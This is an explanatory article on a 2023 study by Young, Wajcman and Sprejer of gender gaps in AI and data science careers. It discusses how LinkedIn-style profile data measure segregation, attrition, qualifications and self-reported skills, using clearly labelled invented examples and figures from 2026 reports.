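# Young, Wajcman and Sprejer on gender inequality in AI and data science careers

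## The study and what online career data can show

*Mind the gender gap* (2023), by Erin Young, Judy Wajcman and Laila Sprejer, is a peer-reviewed study of how women's and men's careers differ in artificial intelligence (AI) and in data science, the work of drawing usable findings from large bodies of data. It appeared in the journal *New Technology, Work and Employment*. Two years earlier, the same researchers wrote a policy briefing, "Where are the women? Mapping the gender job gap in AI", for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The briefing put women's share of AI and data science professionals in the UK at about 20%, a figure that the institute's *Rebalancing Innovation* (2023) repeats. The article focuses more on which jobs women and men hold once they are in the field, how high they rise and whether they leave.

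### The project and its two publications

Wajcman is a sociologist of work and technology and an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics. According to LSE, she led the Alan Turing Institute's Women in Data Science and AI project between 2019 and 2025. Young worked on it as a postdoctoral fellow, and the Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report 2021-2022* (2023) names her and Wajcman as the project's leaders. Young's Oxford doctorate was on how interdisciplinary research and development projects work in practice, according to TU Wien's *Erin Lorelie Young*. Sprejer is the third author of both the briefing and the article.

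The project was part of the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy programme and aimed to inform measures that would bring more women into the field. In *Where are the women?*, a set of slides presenting the briefing, Wajcman and Young (2021) divide the work into three areas: mapping women's participation in the UK and globally, studying workplace cultures, and studying bias in the design of AI. In January 2022 the Institute drew on the findings in its response to a House of Commons committee's inquiry into diversity in science and technology.

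In their abstract, Young and colleagues describe data science and AI as a rare chance to observe how technical careers become gendered while those careers are still taking shape. The history of computing shows why that chance is valuable. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Gender Gap in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), employers largely regarded programming as women's work during the Second World War. As the occupation gained money and influence, more men entered it, and the women already there ended up in less prestigious specialisms. Historians had to reconstruct that shift afterwards, but researchers who start early enough in AI can hope to record a similar one as it happens.

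Official statistics are a poor instrument for this. A labour survey that counts everyone in computing together cannot show whether women cluster in one kind of data job and men in another. Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, citing the 2021 briefing, points out that government figures lack detail on job titles and pay within computing, which hides any hierarchy forming between AI, data science and their neighbours. Company figures do not fill the hole, since the large technology firms publish them in fragments, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation notes. Definitions differ as well. The Royal Statistical Society's *IMA, RSS & LMS Women and Diversity Committee Response* (2021), written with two mathematical societies, complains that organisations each define science and technology work in their own way, so that estimates of diversity vary widely. (The document bears the date January 2021,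 evidently a slip for 2022, since it cites events of December 2021.)

Online profiles can offer more detail than official sources because people list their own job titles, employers, dates, degrees and skills, and many update them when they change jobs. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* (2018) reports that LinkedIn, the professional networking site, is updated continuously, while an official US source is updated once every five years and has no comparable information on skills.

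The briefing and the article cover much of the same ground. Wajcman and Young group the briefing's findings under diverging career trajectories, job turnover and attrition, industry differences, self-reported skills and the qualification gap, with a separate case study of online data science platforms. In the article's abstract, Young and colleagues report disparities in jobs, qualifications, seniority, industry, attrition and self-confidence. The article seems to develop the briefing's analysis into a scholarly paper, though it is unclear from the abstract whether the two use the same dataset. In *Feminism confronts AI*, a book chapter from the same year, Wajcman and Young (2023) place the material in the longer history of feminist thought about technology.

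This account of the article is based on its abstract and related publications, not its full text, a limitation that matters most for the data. The abstract describes "a unique cross-country data set" and an "innovative data science methodology", but neither it nor the slides state where the profiles came from, how many there were, which countries they covered or how the researchers sorted the jobs. The heading "self-reported skills" suggests that people wrote their own profiles, and the general strengths and weaknesses of such data are well documented.

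### From a profile to a finding

LinkedIn has published the clearest description of how to turn career profiles into workforce statistics. Its procedures may differ from those of Young and colleagues, but anyone who works from profiles has to make the same kinds of decisions.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a methodological note on its AI website called *LinkedIn data*. Under the note's rule, a country qualifies for inclusion if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force and it has at least 10 AI hires in any given month. India falls short on coverage, but the compilers included it because of its economic importance and warned that its data may be less complete.

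Such a rule guards against too little data, but not against data that is uneven between women and men, because it treats them as one population. LinkedIn's *Gender Equity in the Workplace*, an analysis of the site's members in 2022, acknowledges that its results depend on how people use the site, which varies with professional, social and regional culture.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change a result. Suppose a country has 10,000 people in AI jobs, 3,000 women and 7,000 men, and that 60% of the women and 80% of the men have a profile.

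| Invented numbers | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual AI workforce | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30.0% |
| People with a profile | 1,800 | 5,600 | 24.3% |
| People with a profile, after 300 more women join the site | 2,100 | 5,600 | 27.3% |

A researcher who counts profiles will report that women make up 24.3% of the workforce, almost six percentage points too low. In general, if *s* is women's true share and *w* and *m* are the proportions of women and men who have profiles, then

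measured share = *sw* / (*sw* + (1 − *s*)*m*).

Only the ratio of *w* to *m* matters. A site that reached a fifth of each sex would correctly put women's share at 30%, while the site in the example gets it wrong despite holding profiles for 74% of the workforce. In the last row of the table, 300 women who already had AI jobs create profiles, and the measured share rises by three points although nobody is hired. This is in some ways more troublesome, because it would look like progress on a chart.

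Researchers can test for this by comparing profile data with an official count. *Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* begins by comparing LinkedIn's gender ratios with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the check works only for occupations that the official source counts separately. For the newest jobs, where profiles are most useful, there may be nothing to compare them with.

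Gender inference means assigning a gender to a profile from a first name or pronouns when the person has not stated one. LinkedIn does this for its own analysis and leaves out anyone it cannot place as a man or a woman. Non-binary people are therefore either left out of the figures or, if their first name suggests a gender, counted under the wrong one. Inference from names can also be wrong because both sexes use some names, and some names common for men in one country are common for women in another.

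When men are the majority, misreading the names of men and women at the same rate inflates the count of women. If the software misread 5% of each group in the example, which has 1,800 women and 5,600 men with profiles, it would count 90 women as men and 280 men as women. The measured share of women would rise from 24.3% to 26.9%. Here the misreading happens to hide part of the first mistake, and a reader could not detect either one from the final figure. LinkedIn's page gives no error rate for its own inferences.

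The researcher must then decide which jobs count as AI. Titles are messy, and people with the same title may do different work. According to *LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn groups its members' titles into about 15,000 occupations and then into about 3,600 broader jobs. It labels one of these broader jobs, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist, an AI job if AI skills are common enough among the people who hold it. Anyone in such a job counts as AI talent, whatever skills they list. This is sensible because, if women list fewer technical skills than men who do the same work, a count based on each person's own list would miss more women than men.

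The precaution helps only partly, since the label still depends on the skills members report. A job on the boundary could fall outside the definition because the people in it, perhaps mostly women, describe their work in other terms. The grouping also ignores seniority, so a study of who reaches the top needs a second classification by rank. This is difficult because a "lead" may manage forty people at one firm and none at another.

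Once the jobs are classified, researchers can use the dates on each profile to put a person's career in order. Turnover is the rate at which people leave a job, including for another in the same field, while attrition is the rate at which they leave an occupation or industry altogether. A move from one AI company to another adds only to turnover, but a move from AI into teaching adds to both.

Online profiles show when people start jobs more reliably than when they leave them. People have a reason to announce a new post, but someone who leaves the workforce may never update their profile, so the old job appears to continue for years. A gap between two jobs might mean parental leave, illness, unemployment or a forgotten entry. LinkedIn has added an option to show career breaks, but it helps only when people use it. Selecting profiles by current job title also excludes everyone who has left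 AI, which makes attrition impossible to measure unless the sample also includes people who used to hold AI jobs.

The last step is to compare the women with the men. A raw difference in seniority may partly reflect age, because if the women in a young field entered it more recently, fewer of them will have had time to become directors. A fair comparison therefore matches women with men who have similar experience and work in the same country and the same kind of job. Each added condition shrinks the groups and makes the result less certain. Even a careful comparison can't explain the differences it finds. A profile can show that a woman left a data science job after two years, but not whether she left for better money or because of a hostile manager.

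Career profiles do not normally include pay or race, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether women in AI earn less than men in the same job, or whether the careers of Black women differ from those of white women. The Heinrich Böll Foundation observes that intersectional data, which capture how gender combines with race, class and other sources of disadvantage, remain severely limited for the AI workforce. The Turing project had the same problem in its later work on venture capital. In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute announced that the team would use interviews and focus groups to study other forms of marginalisation, because the available data were insufficient.

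### A proposal for an intersectional dataset

In a 2025 chapter, Vargas-Solar proposes building a better dataset by combining LinkedIn profiles with records from other sites. These include ORCID and Google Scholar, where researchers list publications, and GitHub, Kaggle and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code, enter competitions or answer questions. The dataset would first cover professionals in France. The proposed pipeline would clean and anonymise the records, add details of education, career moves and publications, and then check entries against independent sources. Voluntary surveys and employers' reports would supply some of the information missing from profiles.

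The proposed measures are similar to the briefing's headings, and Vargas-Solar gives formulas for several of them. The turnover rate is the number of people who change roles in a period, divided by the number employed at its start. The attrition rate is the number who leave the industry in that period, divided by the same starting number. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio, and a value above 1 means women change roles or leave the industry more often than men.

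Young, Wajcman and Sprejer use an imaginary company to show why turnover and attrition need to be measured separately. The company employs 200 women and 300 men. Over a year, 15 women and 25 men change roles, so turnover is 7.5% for women and 8.3% for men, a women-to-men ratio of 0.90. In the same year, 18 women and 12 men leave the industry, so attrition is 9% for women and 4% for men, a ratio of 2.25. A manager who looked only at the turnover ratio would conclude that women were more settled than men. The chapter reports no results from a finished dataset.

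In the chapter, Vargas-Solar counts a change of role as turnover, which could include a promotion within the same firm. The chapter uses "qualification gap" to mean the share of the skills a job requires that its holder lacks. In the briefing and the article, it means a difference in formal education between women and men in comparable jobs. Two entries in the chapter's reference list attach the 2023 article's digital identifier to other authors and titles, so the chapter's citations are worth checking.

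The design is weakest on race and social class, which it needs to be intersectional. Where profiles do not state race, Vargas-Solar suggests looking for hints in the countries where a person originated, studied and worked. For social class, the suggested hints are the type and reputation of the person's university. Both are rougher guides than a first name is to gender. A Black engineer born, educated and employed in Paris would look the same in such data as a white colleague with the same career, and a scholarship student at an elite school would look the same as a classmate from an elite family. The planned surveys seem a more reliable source because people could report their race and class directly.

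## Segregation by role, industry and seniority

Occupational segregation is the uneven spread of women and men across kinds of job (horizontal segregation) and ranks (vertical segregation). Both differ from women's overall share of a field. If women hold a tenth of a company's jobs, there is no segregation as long as they also hold a tenth of the jobs in every role and at every rank. A company can also have equal numbers of women and men and be completely segregated, with all the women in one job and all the men in another.

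### Measuring the divide

A standard measure of horizontal segregation is the index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − mᵢ/M|

Here *wᵢ* is the number of women in role *i*, and *W* is the number of women in all roles. *mᵢ* and *M* are the same counts for men, and Σ means adding over all roles. The vertical bars mean that each difference is counted as positive. D is 0 when women and men have the same spread across roles, and 1 when no role contains both. D equals the proportion of women who would have to change roles to match the men's spread.

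The team in this table is imaginary and only illustrates the arithmetic. The index does not appear in the abstract of the 2023 article.

| Imaginary team | Women | Men | Proportion of all women | Proportion of all men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 30 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Machine learning engineers | 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

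D is half of 1.00, or 0.5. If 20 of the 40 women moved from analysis to engineering, a quarter of the women would be analysts, the same proportion as among the men, and D would fall to zero. If the company instead doubled the number of men in each role, women's share of the team would drop from 40% to 25%, but D would stay at 0.5 because the proportion of men in each role would not change.

The result depends on how finely the researcher divides the jobs. If the company called everyone on this team a "data professional", there would be one role and D would be zero. The index also doesn't depend on the order of the categories, so it would be the same whether women filled the bottom ranks or the top ones. This makes it a poor measure of vertical segregation. Comparing women's share at each rank is simpler and more informative.

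### Different paths within AI

Young and colleagues find disparities in jobs, seniority and industry that they call structural, meaning that women's and men's careers follow different paths. Neither the abstract nor the briefing slides by Wajcman and Young give figures for these disparities.

According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, a 2018 World Economic Forum analysis found that women were 22% of AI professionals on LinkedIn and that their career trajectories differed from men's. This is very close to the 2023 article's conclusion. The trade publication CXOToday reports that women were more likely to be data analysts, researchers and information managers, while men were more likely to be software engineers, heads of engineering and chief executives. Women in AI also worked more often in non-profit organisations, healthcare and education, where women were already a large part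 of the workforce.

Young and colleagues read this kind of pattern as reflecting the history of computing, in which women ended up in the less prestigious specialisms as programming gained status. On this reading, the main issue in AI is which kinds of work gain prestige and who does them. If men build the models while women prepare or analyse the data, AI has repeated computing's earlier ranking of technical work.

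The parallel with computing is incomplete. Men moved into computing work that many women were already doing, but none of the figures for AI show that women once held most of the prestigious jobs and then lost that majority. The evidence therefore supports the view that AI is again sorting men and women into different jobs more than the view that men are again displacing women.

One rival explanation is that men may get the engineering jobs because more men have studied for them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2021* (2021) argues that women with technical degrees are scarce partly because experiences in classrooms and technology firms signal to women that the work is for men. The Forum and LinkedIn tested part of this by studying people who changed jobs. They scored how similar the skills in the old and new jobs were, and picked out moves that scored below 40 out of 100.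 They then calculated how far women's rate of such moves fell short of men's, as a percentage of the men's rate.

The shortfall was 58% in cloud computing and 42% in engineering. In data and AI there was almost none, and about 48% of both the women and the men who entered came from jobs with quite different skills. This weakens the supply argument, since evidently neither sex needed a closely matching background. The near absence of a shortfall also casts doubt on the idea that women face a special barrier to entering data and AI. They may instead face a barrier to the best jobs within the field, which "data and AI" is too broad a category to show.

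### Evidence from 2026

LinkedIn's recent figures do separate some of those jobs. In August 2026 LinkedIn published two studies, *The AI Talent Divide*, on hiring, pay and education in the United States, and *The AI Triple Penalty*, on women in AI roles, AI companies and AI leadership across 27 countries. (The accompanying method note says 24 countries.)

The US study counted hires from members' employment histories and measured pay from job advertisements. Women were 26% of hires into AI jobs in 2025, compared with 50% of hires into other occupations. The typical advertisement for an AI job listed about $177,000 a year, more than double the $80,000 for a non-AI job.

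The division is sharper within AI. Men took 82% of new jobs as a "member of technical staff", according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*. This title is common in AI laboratories for people who combine research and engineering, and the median listed pay for these jobs was $223,000. Data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn, were split about evenly between women and men. Their median pay was $51,000, which is less than the typical job outside AI pays.

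This fits the historical reading well, but pay and women's share do not line up neatly across the senior jobs. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, gives pay of about $300,000 for a director of AI and $236,000 for a head of AI. Women hold 26% of the director roles and 20% of the head roles, so the better-paid job has more women. LinkedIn lists director of AI among the jobs where women's representation is "even lower", although 26% is the same as their share of all AI hires. (Burleigh also puts a member of technical staff at roughly $245,000, so the published pay figures are best read as approximate.)

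The international study covered roughly 15,000 companies with at least 50 LinkedIn members each, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. LinkedIn counted people as AI talent if they had ever held an AI occupation or showed at least two AI engineering skills. It classed a company as an AI firm if such people made up at least 10% of its workforce.

The three "penalties" are all differences in percentage points:

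- Women's share of AI roles is about 10 points below their share of non-AI roles.
- Women's share of the workforce is about 5 points lower at AI firms than at comparable companies.
- The gender gap is about 15 points wider in the C-suite, the group of top executives, than below it.

Burleigh reports these gaps as percentages rather than percentage points, which would make them much smaller. A share 10 percentage points below 45% is 35%, while one 10% below it is 40.5%.

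AI companies may have a lower share of women partly because more of their jobs are AI roles, which women are less likely to hold. But the mix of jobs cannot fully explain the gap, because Carrier Management also reports that women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere.

Women hold 13% of C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies, a figure that covers only executives who lead on AI. Electronic Specifier's *What price do we pay if women aren’t helping to build AI?* contrasts this with women's 45% share of the workforce at equivalent non-AI companies, which mixes the effect of rank with the effect of company type. A better comparison is with AI executives outside the AI industry, about 19% of whom are women, according to Carrier Management.

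The next table compares ranks within AI. Its entry-level figure deserves less confidence than the others because it comes only from Shopifreaks' *Women hold 31% of AI leadership roles* (2026), an e-commerce news site's summary of LinkedIn's work.

| Level | Women's share in AI | Women's share in general |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 29% | Close to 50% |
| Director or above | 31% | About 38% |
| C-suite | 13% | About 25% |

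In the wider workforce, women's share falls steadily with rank. In AI it is low from the start, is no lower among directors and above, and then drops by more than half in the C-suite. These numbers suggest that AI loses women mainly at entry and at the very top, rather than at each layer, as Burleigh writes. However, the table does not follow one group of people through their careers. Its rows may cover different populations, and many AI directors probably came from other fields instead of rising from junior AI jobs.

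*The AI Boom Is Here, but Where Are the Women?* (2024), by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, uses a broader definition that combines data, analytics and AI roles. It found the more usual pattern, in which women's share falls with seniority. Women held 39% of these roles overall and 29% of executive jobs, while junior jobs were closer to parity. Women spent longer than men in junior roles and were less likely to be promoted. Women leaving the field could also reduce their numbers in senior roles.

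Women's underrepresentation among AI hires seems to begin before employers choose whom to hire. Men were 71% of applicants for US AI roles in 2017, according to AI Index data that Nesta cites. Women's share was therefore about 29%, not far above their 26% of hires in 2025. The years and methods differ, and a reputation for hostility can put women off applying, but biased selection from an evenly mixed pool is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

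The World Economic Forum and LinkedIn returned to the subject in September 2026, in the Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). Women were less represented at every level in AI companies than in comparable companies, according to *AI risks wider gender inequality in jobs market* (2026), an AFP report published by BNN Bloomberg. At the launch, LinkedIn's Sue Duke said that women hold one in five AI engineering roles, and the Forum's Saadia Zahidi said that AI is disrupting the kinds of white-collar work in which women are concentrated. Segregation could therefore limit women's access to the new jobs while leaving them more exposed to disruption in the old ones.

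People also reach the top of AI companies by founding them. The Alan Turing Institute examined UK venture capital from 2012 to 2022 and found that companies founded only by women accounted for 2.1% of AI startup deals and raised 0.3% of the capital. Across all sectors, they accounted for 4.9% of deals and raised 1.2% of the capital.

All-female teams would be rare in AI even if investors were unbiased. If every startup had two founders, drawn at random from a field that is 20% women, 4% of the teams would be all female, 32% mixed and 64% all male. The actual shares of deals were 2.1%, 18.3% and 79.6%. Women were scarcer among funded founders than this simple model predicts, but it is unclear from these figures whether fewer women started companies or investors turned more of them down.

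### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for women's share of AI range from a fifth to well over a third, and all of them could be correct.

| Women's share | Group counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | AI and data science professionals in the UK, 2021 | Alan Turing Institute |
| About 20% | AI engineering roles, 2026 | BNN Bloomberg |
| 22% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, 2018 | Nesta |
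| 26% | People hired into AI jobs in the US during 2025 | LinkedIn |
| 32.4% | Data and AI roles in 20 economies, 2021 | World Economic Forum |
| 39% | Data, analytics and AI roles, 2024 | Revelio Labs |

Differing definitions probably account for much of the range. In the imaginary team, women are 18% of the engineers and 67% of the analysts, so a researcher who counts only engineers will report 18%, while one who counts both will report 40%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the team is segregated by role. If women and men were spread across roles in the same proportions, women's share would be 40% under any definition.

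Women's share of AI talent also varies by country. In Singapore it was nearly 35% in 2023, against an average of 26.8% across countries, according to *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The UK figure of 20% partly reflects the low share of women in the country's technology industry as a whole. Women make up barely a fifth of the UK technology workforce, according to the foreword to a report by BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing.

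LinkedIn's 26% is women's share of people hired into AI jobs over a period (a flow), while the other figures in the table describe the people who hold AI jobs at one moment (a stock). The same hiring figure can raise or lower women's share of jobs, depending on where that share began. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI workers and hires 20,000 newcomers, of whom 26% are women, and nobody leaves. If women began with 20% of the jobs, their share rises to 21%. If they began with 30%, it falls to 29.3%. Hires may also include people moving between AI companies, who do not change the stock.

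### Whether the gap is closing

Comparisons of women's share are most reliable within a single series. Across series, the share appears to rise from 22% in 2018 to 32.4% in 2021 and then fall to 26.8% in 2023, but changes of definition are a likelier cause than large numbers of women entering and leaving the field. LinkedIn's later series also puts the share at 24.9% in 2016, higher than the Forum's figure for 2018. Job titles keep changing too, and "AI engineer" has recently overtaken "machine learning engineer" as the most common AI role on LinkedIn.

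Several of those comparisons show progress. In the OECD.AI data, women's share of people with AI engineering skills rose from 24.9% in 2016 to 26.8% in 2023, and it increased in 33 of 43 countries in the last year of that period. A World Economic Forum publication, citing 2025 research with LinkedIn, reports that the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. Progress across so many countries is hard to dismiss, even though all the data come from LinkedIn.

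The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve* reports a similar pattern in neighbouring occupations. Between 2012 and 2022, women's share rose from 27% to 31% among science and engineering professionals and from 25% to 32% among chief executives. The people who develop and maintain AI systems make up just over 0.3% of employment in OECD countries and remain mostly male.

Women's share of AI engineering talent rose by 1.9 percentage points in seven years, and at that rate it would take about 85 more years to reach half. Other series show no gain. The Forum's figure for 2021, 32.4%, was 0.1 points lower than in February 2018, even though many new people were entering data and AI. Revelio Labs found that women's share of its broader group had fallen over the previous decade.

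In the OECD.AI data, women's share of AI engineering talent rose from 27% to 29% in education and by two to three points in technology, manufacturing and professional services, but fell from 31% to 28% in finance. By 2023 the shares in these industries all lay between 23% and 30%, a much smaller gap than the one between technical staff and annotators. At least in these industries, gender segregation seems to be stronger by role than by industry.

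Segregation could grow even as women's overall share rises. If the imaginary company hired 20 more women, all as analysts, women would go from 40% to 50% of the team, but D would rise from 0.50 to 0.58. To rule this out for AI, researchers would need women's share of each role over several years, using the same definitions throughout. LinkedIn's 2026 release gives hiring shares by role only for 2025, so there is considerably better evidence that more women are entering AI than that they are getting the same jobs as men.

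## Attrition, qualifications and self-reported skills

Women's share of AI jobs depends on who leaves as well as who joins. Suppose a machine learning engineer moves from a software company to a cloud computing firm, and later to an AI laboratory. Both moves count as turnover but not attrition, because she is still a machine learning engineer in the technology industry.

A woman who left a technology company in 2022 to build diagnostic software at a hospital would have left the technology industry but not her occupation. Whether she counts as having left depends on how attrition is defined. Women in AI are more likely than men in AI to work in healthcare and education, so a count of people leaving the technology industry may include many women who still work in AI.

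Young and colleagues report a disparity in attrition, but their abstract gives no rates. The closest figure is in evidence that the Royal Statistical Society, Institute of Mathematics and Its Applications and London Mathematical Society gave to a parliamentary committee in January 2022. The societies credit the 2021 briefing with finding that women spend almost half a year less than men in the technology and IT sector, while the reverse is true in most other industries. It is unclear whether this means time in each job, which would point to turnover, or total time in the sector, which would point to attrition. The societies also write that women in data science have higher rates of turnover and attrition, but they give no figures.

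A shorter average stay does not prove that women leave sooner. If more of the women joined recently, their average will be lower even if they go on to stay as long as the men, since someone who joined in 2020 cannot have five years' service by 2021. Women in IT tend to be younger than men. Kalhor, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn*, found that half of the women were aged 25 to 34, while the men were spread more evenly between that group and those aged 35 to 54. A better test would compare women and men who started in the same year and count how many remained after each further year.

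### Reasons for leaving

A job history shows where someone went next, which hints at why they left. A move to a higher rank suggests a better offer and a move to a lower one suggests a problem with the old job, but researchers have to ask people to learn their actual reasons.

The Tech Talent Charter's *Attrition in tech* describes a survey that asked UK women in technology whether they had left a technology job or planned to leave one. Some wanted to leave behind a poor work-life balance, while others were drawn by higher pay or more flexible hours. Because the jobs that drew them were both inside and outside technology, the survey covers turnover as well as attrition.

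The consultancy Oliver Wyman reports on another survey in *Women In UK Tech Could Unlock Up To £3.5 Billion In Growth*. Nearly 80% of the women surveyed had recently left their technology roles or were thinking of leaving. This is not an attrition rate, because many people who think of leaving never do. The figure also needs caution because a chart caption in the same report gives 78% as the share who are *not* looking for a new role. Departures peaked between six and 15 years into a career, and only 3% of the women gave family or caring responsibilities as their reason.

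The UK government's Women in Tech Taskforce, a group of 14 experts and industry leaders, drew on a public call for evidence in March and April 2026. Its *Building a Future Tech Sector That Works for Everyone* (2026) summarises the 570 responses, about 95% of them from women. Of the 390 people who explained what holds back women and other under-represented groups, 56% mentioned workplace culture, 55% a lack of role models, mentors, networks or training, 43% early education and stereotypes, and 27% bias. Separately, 77.9% of respondents said support for people returning to work would improve retention.

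These are views about barriers from people who chose to respond. People who had left technology were not asked why. The "workplace culture" category covers hostile teams, inflexible hours and poor support for parents, so the 56% cannot show which matters most.

The support for help with returning to work could be consistent with Oliver Wyman's 3%, because a woman who comes back from maternity leave, misses two promotions and then resigns may well give her stalled career as the reason. Hostility is also a plausible cause of women leaving. The three societies cite a survey of university computer science and electronic engineering in which 49% of female staff reported bullying or harassment, compared with 34% of male staff. The survey did not track whether those staff later left.

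### How departures change the people who remain

If the women who leave differ from the women who stay, departures will distort any comparison between the women and men still in the field, including comparisons of their promotions.

Kalhor and colleagues used LinkedIn's advertising tool, which estimates how many members match an advertiser's chosen criteria. In June and July 2021 they collected counts for almost 10 million members working in IT in the UK and the US, excluding employees of the five largest technology companies. LinkedIn inferred recent promotions from changes to members' job histories.

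Women were more likely than men to report a recent promotion. Adjusted for age, the rates were 1,173 per 100,000 women and 1,101 per 100,000 men. Adjusted for seniority instead, they were 1,259 and 1,060. Men were more likely to report moving to a new location.

Selective exit could produce this result even if IT employers don't favour women. In an invented example, a company started with 500 women and 500 men who had good prospects of promotion, and another 500 of each who had poor prospects. Half of the women with poor prospects have since left.

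| Invented numbers | Men remaining | Men's promotions | Women remaining | Women's promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |
| Poor prospects | 500 | 20 (4%) | 250 | 9 (3.6%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 750 | 99 (13.2%) |

Women are promoted less often than men within each group, but more often overall, because so many of the women with poor prospects have left and no longer lower the average. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

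Kalhor and colleagues suggest that women who use LinkedIn in a male-dominated industry may be unusually successful and driven. Women may also be more willing than men to announce a promotion online, perhaps because caring duties keep them away from conferences and after-work events. The data cannot separate these explanations, and any overrepresentation of successful, driven women could result from who joins LinkedIn as well as from who leaves IT.

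Revelio Labs' figures for data jobs show that men spend an average of 24 months in junior roles and women spend 27. This can be compatible with the LinkedIn result, because Kalhor and colleagues found little difference between women and men at the lower levels and a large lead for women only among managers and above. Selective exit would produce this pattern of slow early promotion followed by faster promotion for those who remain. Confirming it would take records of everyone hired in a given year, including those who later left.

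### The qualification gap

Young and colleagues report a gap in formal education between women and men in comparable jobs, but it is also unclear from their abstract and the briefing slides which sex has more. If men do, the gap would support the argument that more men have trained for the best jobs, but if women do, it needs a different explanation, and there are two obvious candidates.

Women may be more likely than men to have advanced degrees because they are held to a higher standard, needing a doctorate to get a job that a man can get with a master's degree. Another possible explanation is that women without advanced degrees are more likely to leave, which raises the share with one among those who remain. Suppose a company hires 100 women and 100 men, and 40 in each group have a master's degree. If 30 of the women without one leave over five years and everyone else stays, 57% of the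 remaining women have a master's degree, compared with 40% of the men, even though the company hired both to the same standard.

A snapshot of current employees would look the same in both cases. Hiring and personnel records could tell them apart.

| Evidence | If women face a higher bar at hiring | If less qualified women leave |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with equal qualifications | Women get fewer offers | Women and men get offers at the same rate |
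| Newly hired staff | Women are already better qualified | Women and men are equally qualified |
| The same staff five years later | The gap is about the same | The gap has grown |

The applicants matter because women may wait to apply until they are better qualified than the men who apply. The women hired would then be better qualified than the men even if the employer treated every applicant alike. The two explanations can also overlap. If a company hires fairly but requires only women to have an advanced degree for promotion, women without one may leave as a result. To detect this, researchers would need to compare promotion rates for women and men with the same degree.

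They would also need to know what people studied. Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles*, found that US graduates in computer science, engineering and business held jobs that paid about 44% more than the jobs of graduates in the three lowest-paying fields, which include education, after allowing for degree level and experience. A woman with a master's in sociology may have the same data job as a man with a bachelor's in computer science. She has more formal education, but an employer could reasonably see him as better prepared.

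### From a list of skills to confidence

Young and colleagues also report a disparity in self-confidence. Online profiles do not record confidence, so the researchers probably inferred it from the skills people list, which have their own heading in the briefing slides. Presumably they argue that women list fewer skills than men in similar jobs because women are less sure of their abilities.

The number of skills on a profile depends both on what a person can do and on how that person fills in the form. Dorn and colleagues express this as an equation for group averages, which for men and women becomes

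*R*ₘ − *R*𝓌 = (*S*ₘ − *S*𝓌) + (*e*ₘ − *e*𝓌).

*R* is the average number of skills that men (*m*) or women (*w*) report, *S* is the average number they have, and *e* is the average amount by which they over- or under-report. Low confidence would affect *e*, but so would an out-of-date profile or a habit of writing "Microsoft Office" where someone else lists Word and Excel separately. A researcher can attribute a shorter list to lower confidence only after ruling out a difference in *S* and every other cause of a difference in *e*.

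Dorn and colleagues come closest to doing this. Their paper, revised in May 2025, covers 8.85 million US college graduates who were employed in 2019 and had listed at least one skill. The average profile listed 20 skills. Between the ages of 23 and 26, women listed half a skill fewer than men. The gap widened through their thirties to about three skills by their mid-forties, then stayed roughly constant.

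Differences in occupation explain the gap up to age 28, since it disappeared when the researchers adjusted women's mix of occupations to match that of men the same age. After that, a gap opened between women and men in the same occupation, and differences in occupation explained only a small part of the overall gap.

Differences in how women and men use the site seem less important. Women might update their profiles less often, so the researchers looked separately at people who had changed employer in the previous two years, and so must have edited their profiles, and found about the same gap. Earlier studies reviewed by Kalhor and colleagues also give little evidence that women neglect their profiles. Altenburger and colleagues found in 2017 that female business graduates wrote less in free-text sections but were as likely as men to list skills. Aguado and colleagues found in 2019 that women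 filled in more of the additional sections.

Men might also exaggerate their skills. Dorn and colleagues argue that employers would notice this, so each extra skill would go with a smaller rise in pay for men than for women. The rise was slightly larger for men, at about 0.40% per skill compared with 0.37% for women. This is good evidence against men inflating their lists in proportion to their length. But the comparison would not detect every man adding the same two false skills, because that would lengthen all the lists without changing how much pay rises with each extra skill. The small gap among people in their twenties is stronger evidence against exaggeration, unless overconfidence is much more common among older men.

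A short list of skills can be a sign of expertise. People with doctorates or professional degrees listed fewer skills on average than people with master's degrees, possibly because they left out the basic ones. If women in AI are better qualified than men in the same jobs, they might list fewer skills for that reason alone. To test confidence directly, researchers could ask people to rate their own ability and then measure that ability.

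### Parenthood, skills and pay

Dorn and colleagues think the later gap mostly reflects a real difference in skills, which women gain more slowly because motherhood reduces their working hours. LinkedIn has no data on children or hours, so they combined the profiles with a US census survey. They divided people into 342 groups by age, level of degree and region, and estimated how quickly women and men in each group added skills.

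In groups where women's hours were relatively close to men's, women gained almost 0.9 skills for every skill that men gained. In the other groups, they gained only 0.4. Women's hours were also lower, relative to men's, in groups where more women had children at home. The researchers estimated that without that reduction, women's skills would have followed almost the same path as men's.

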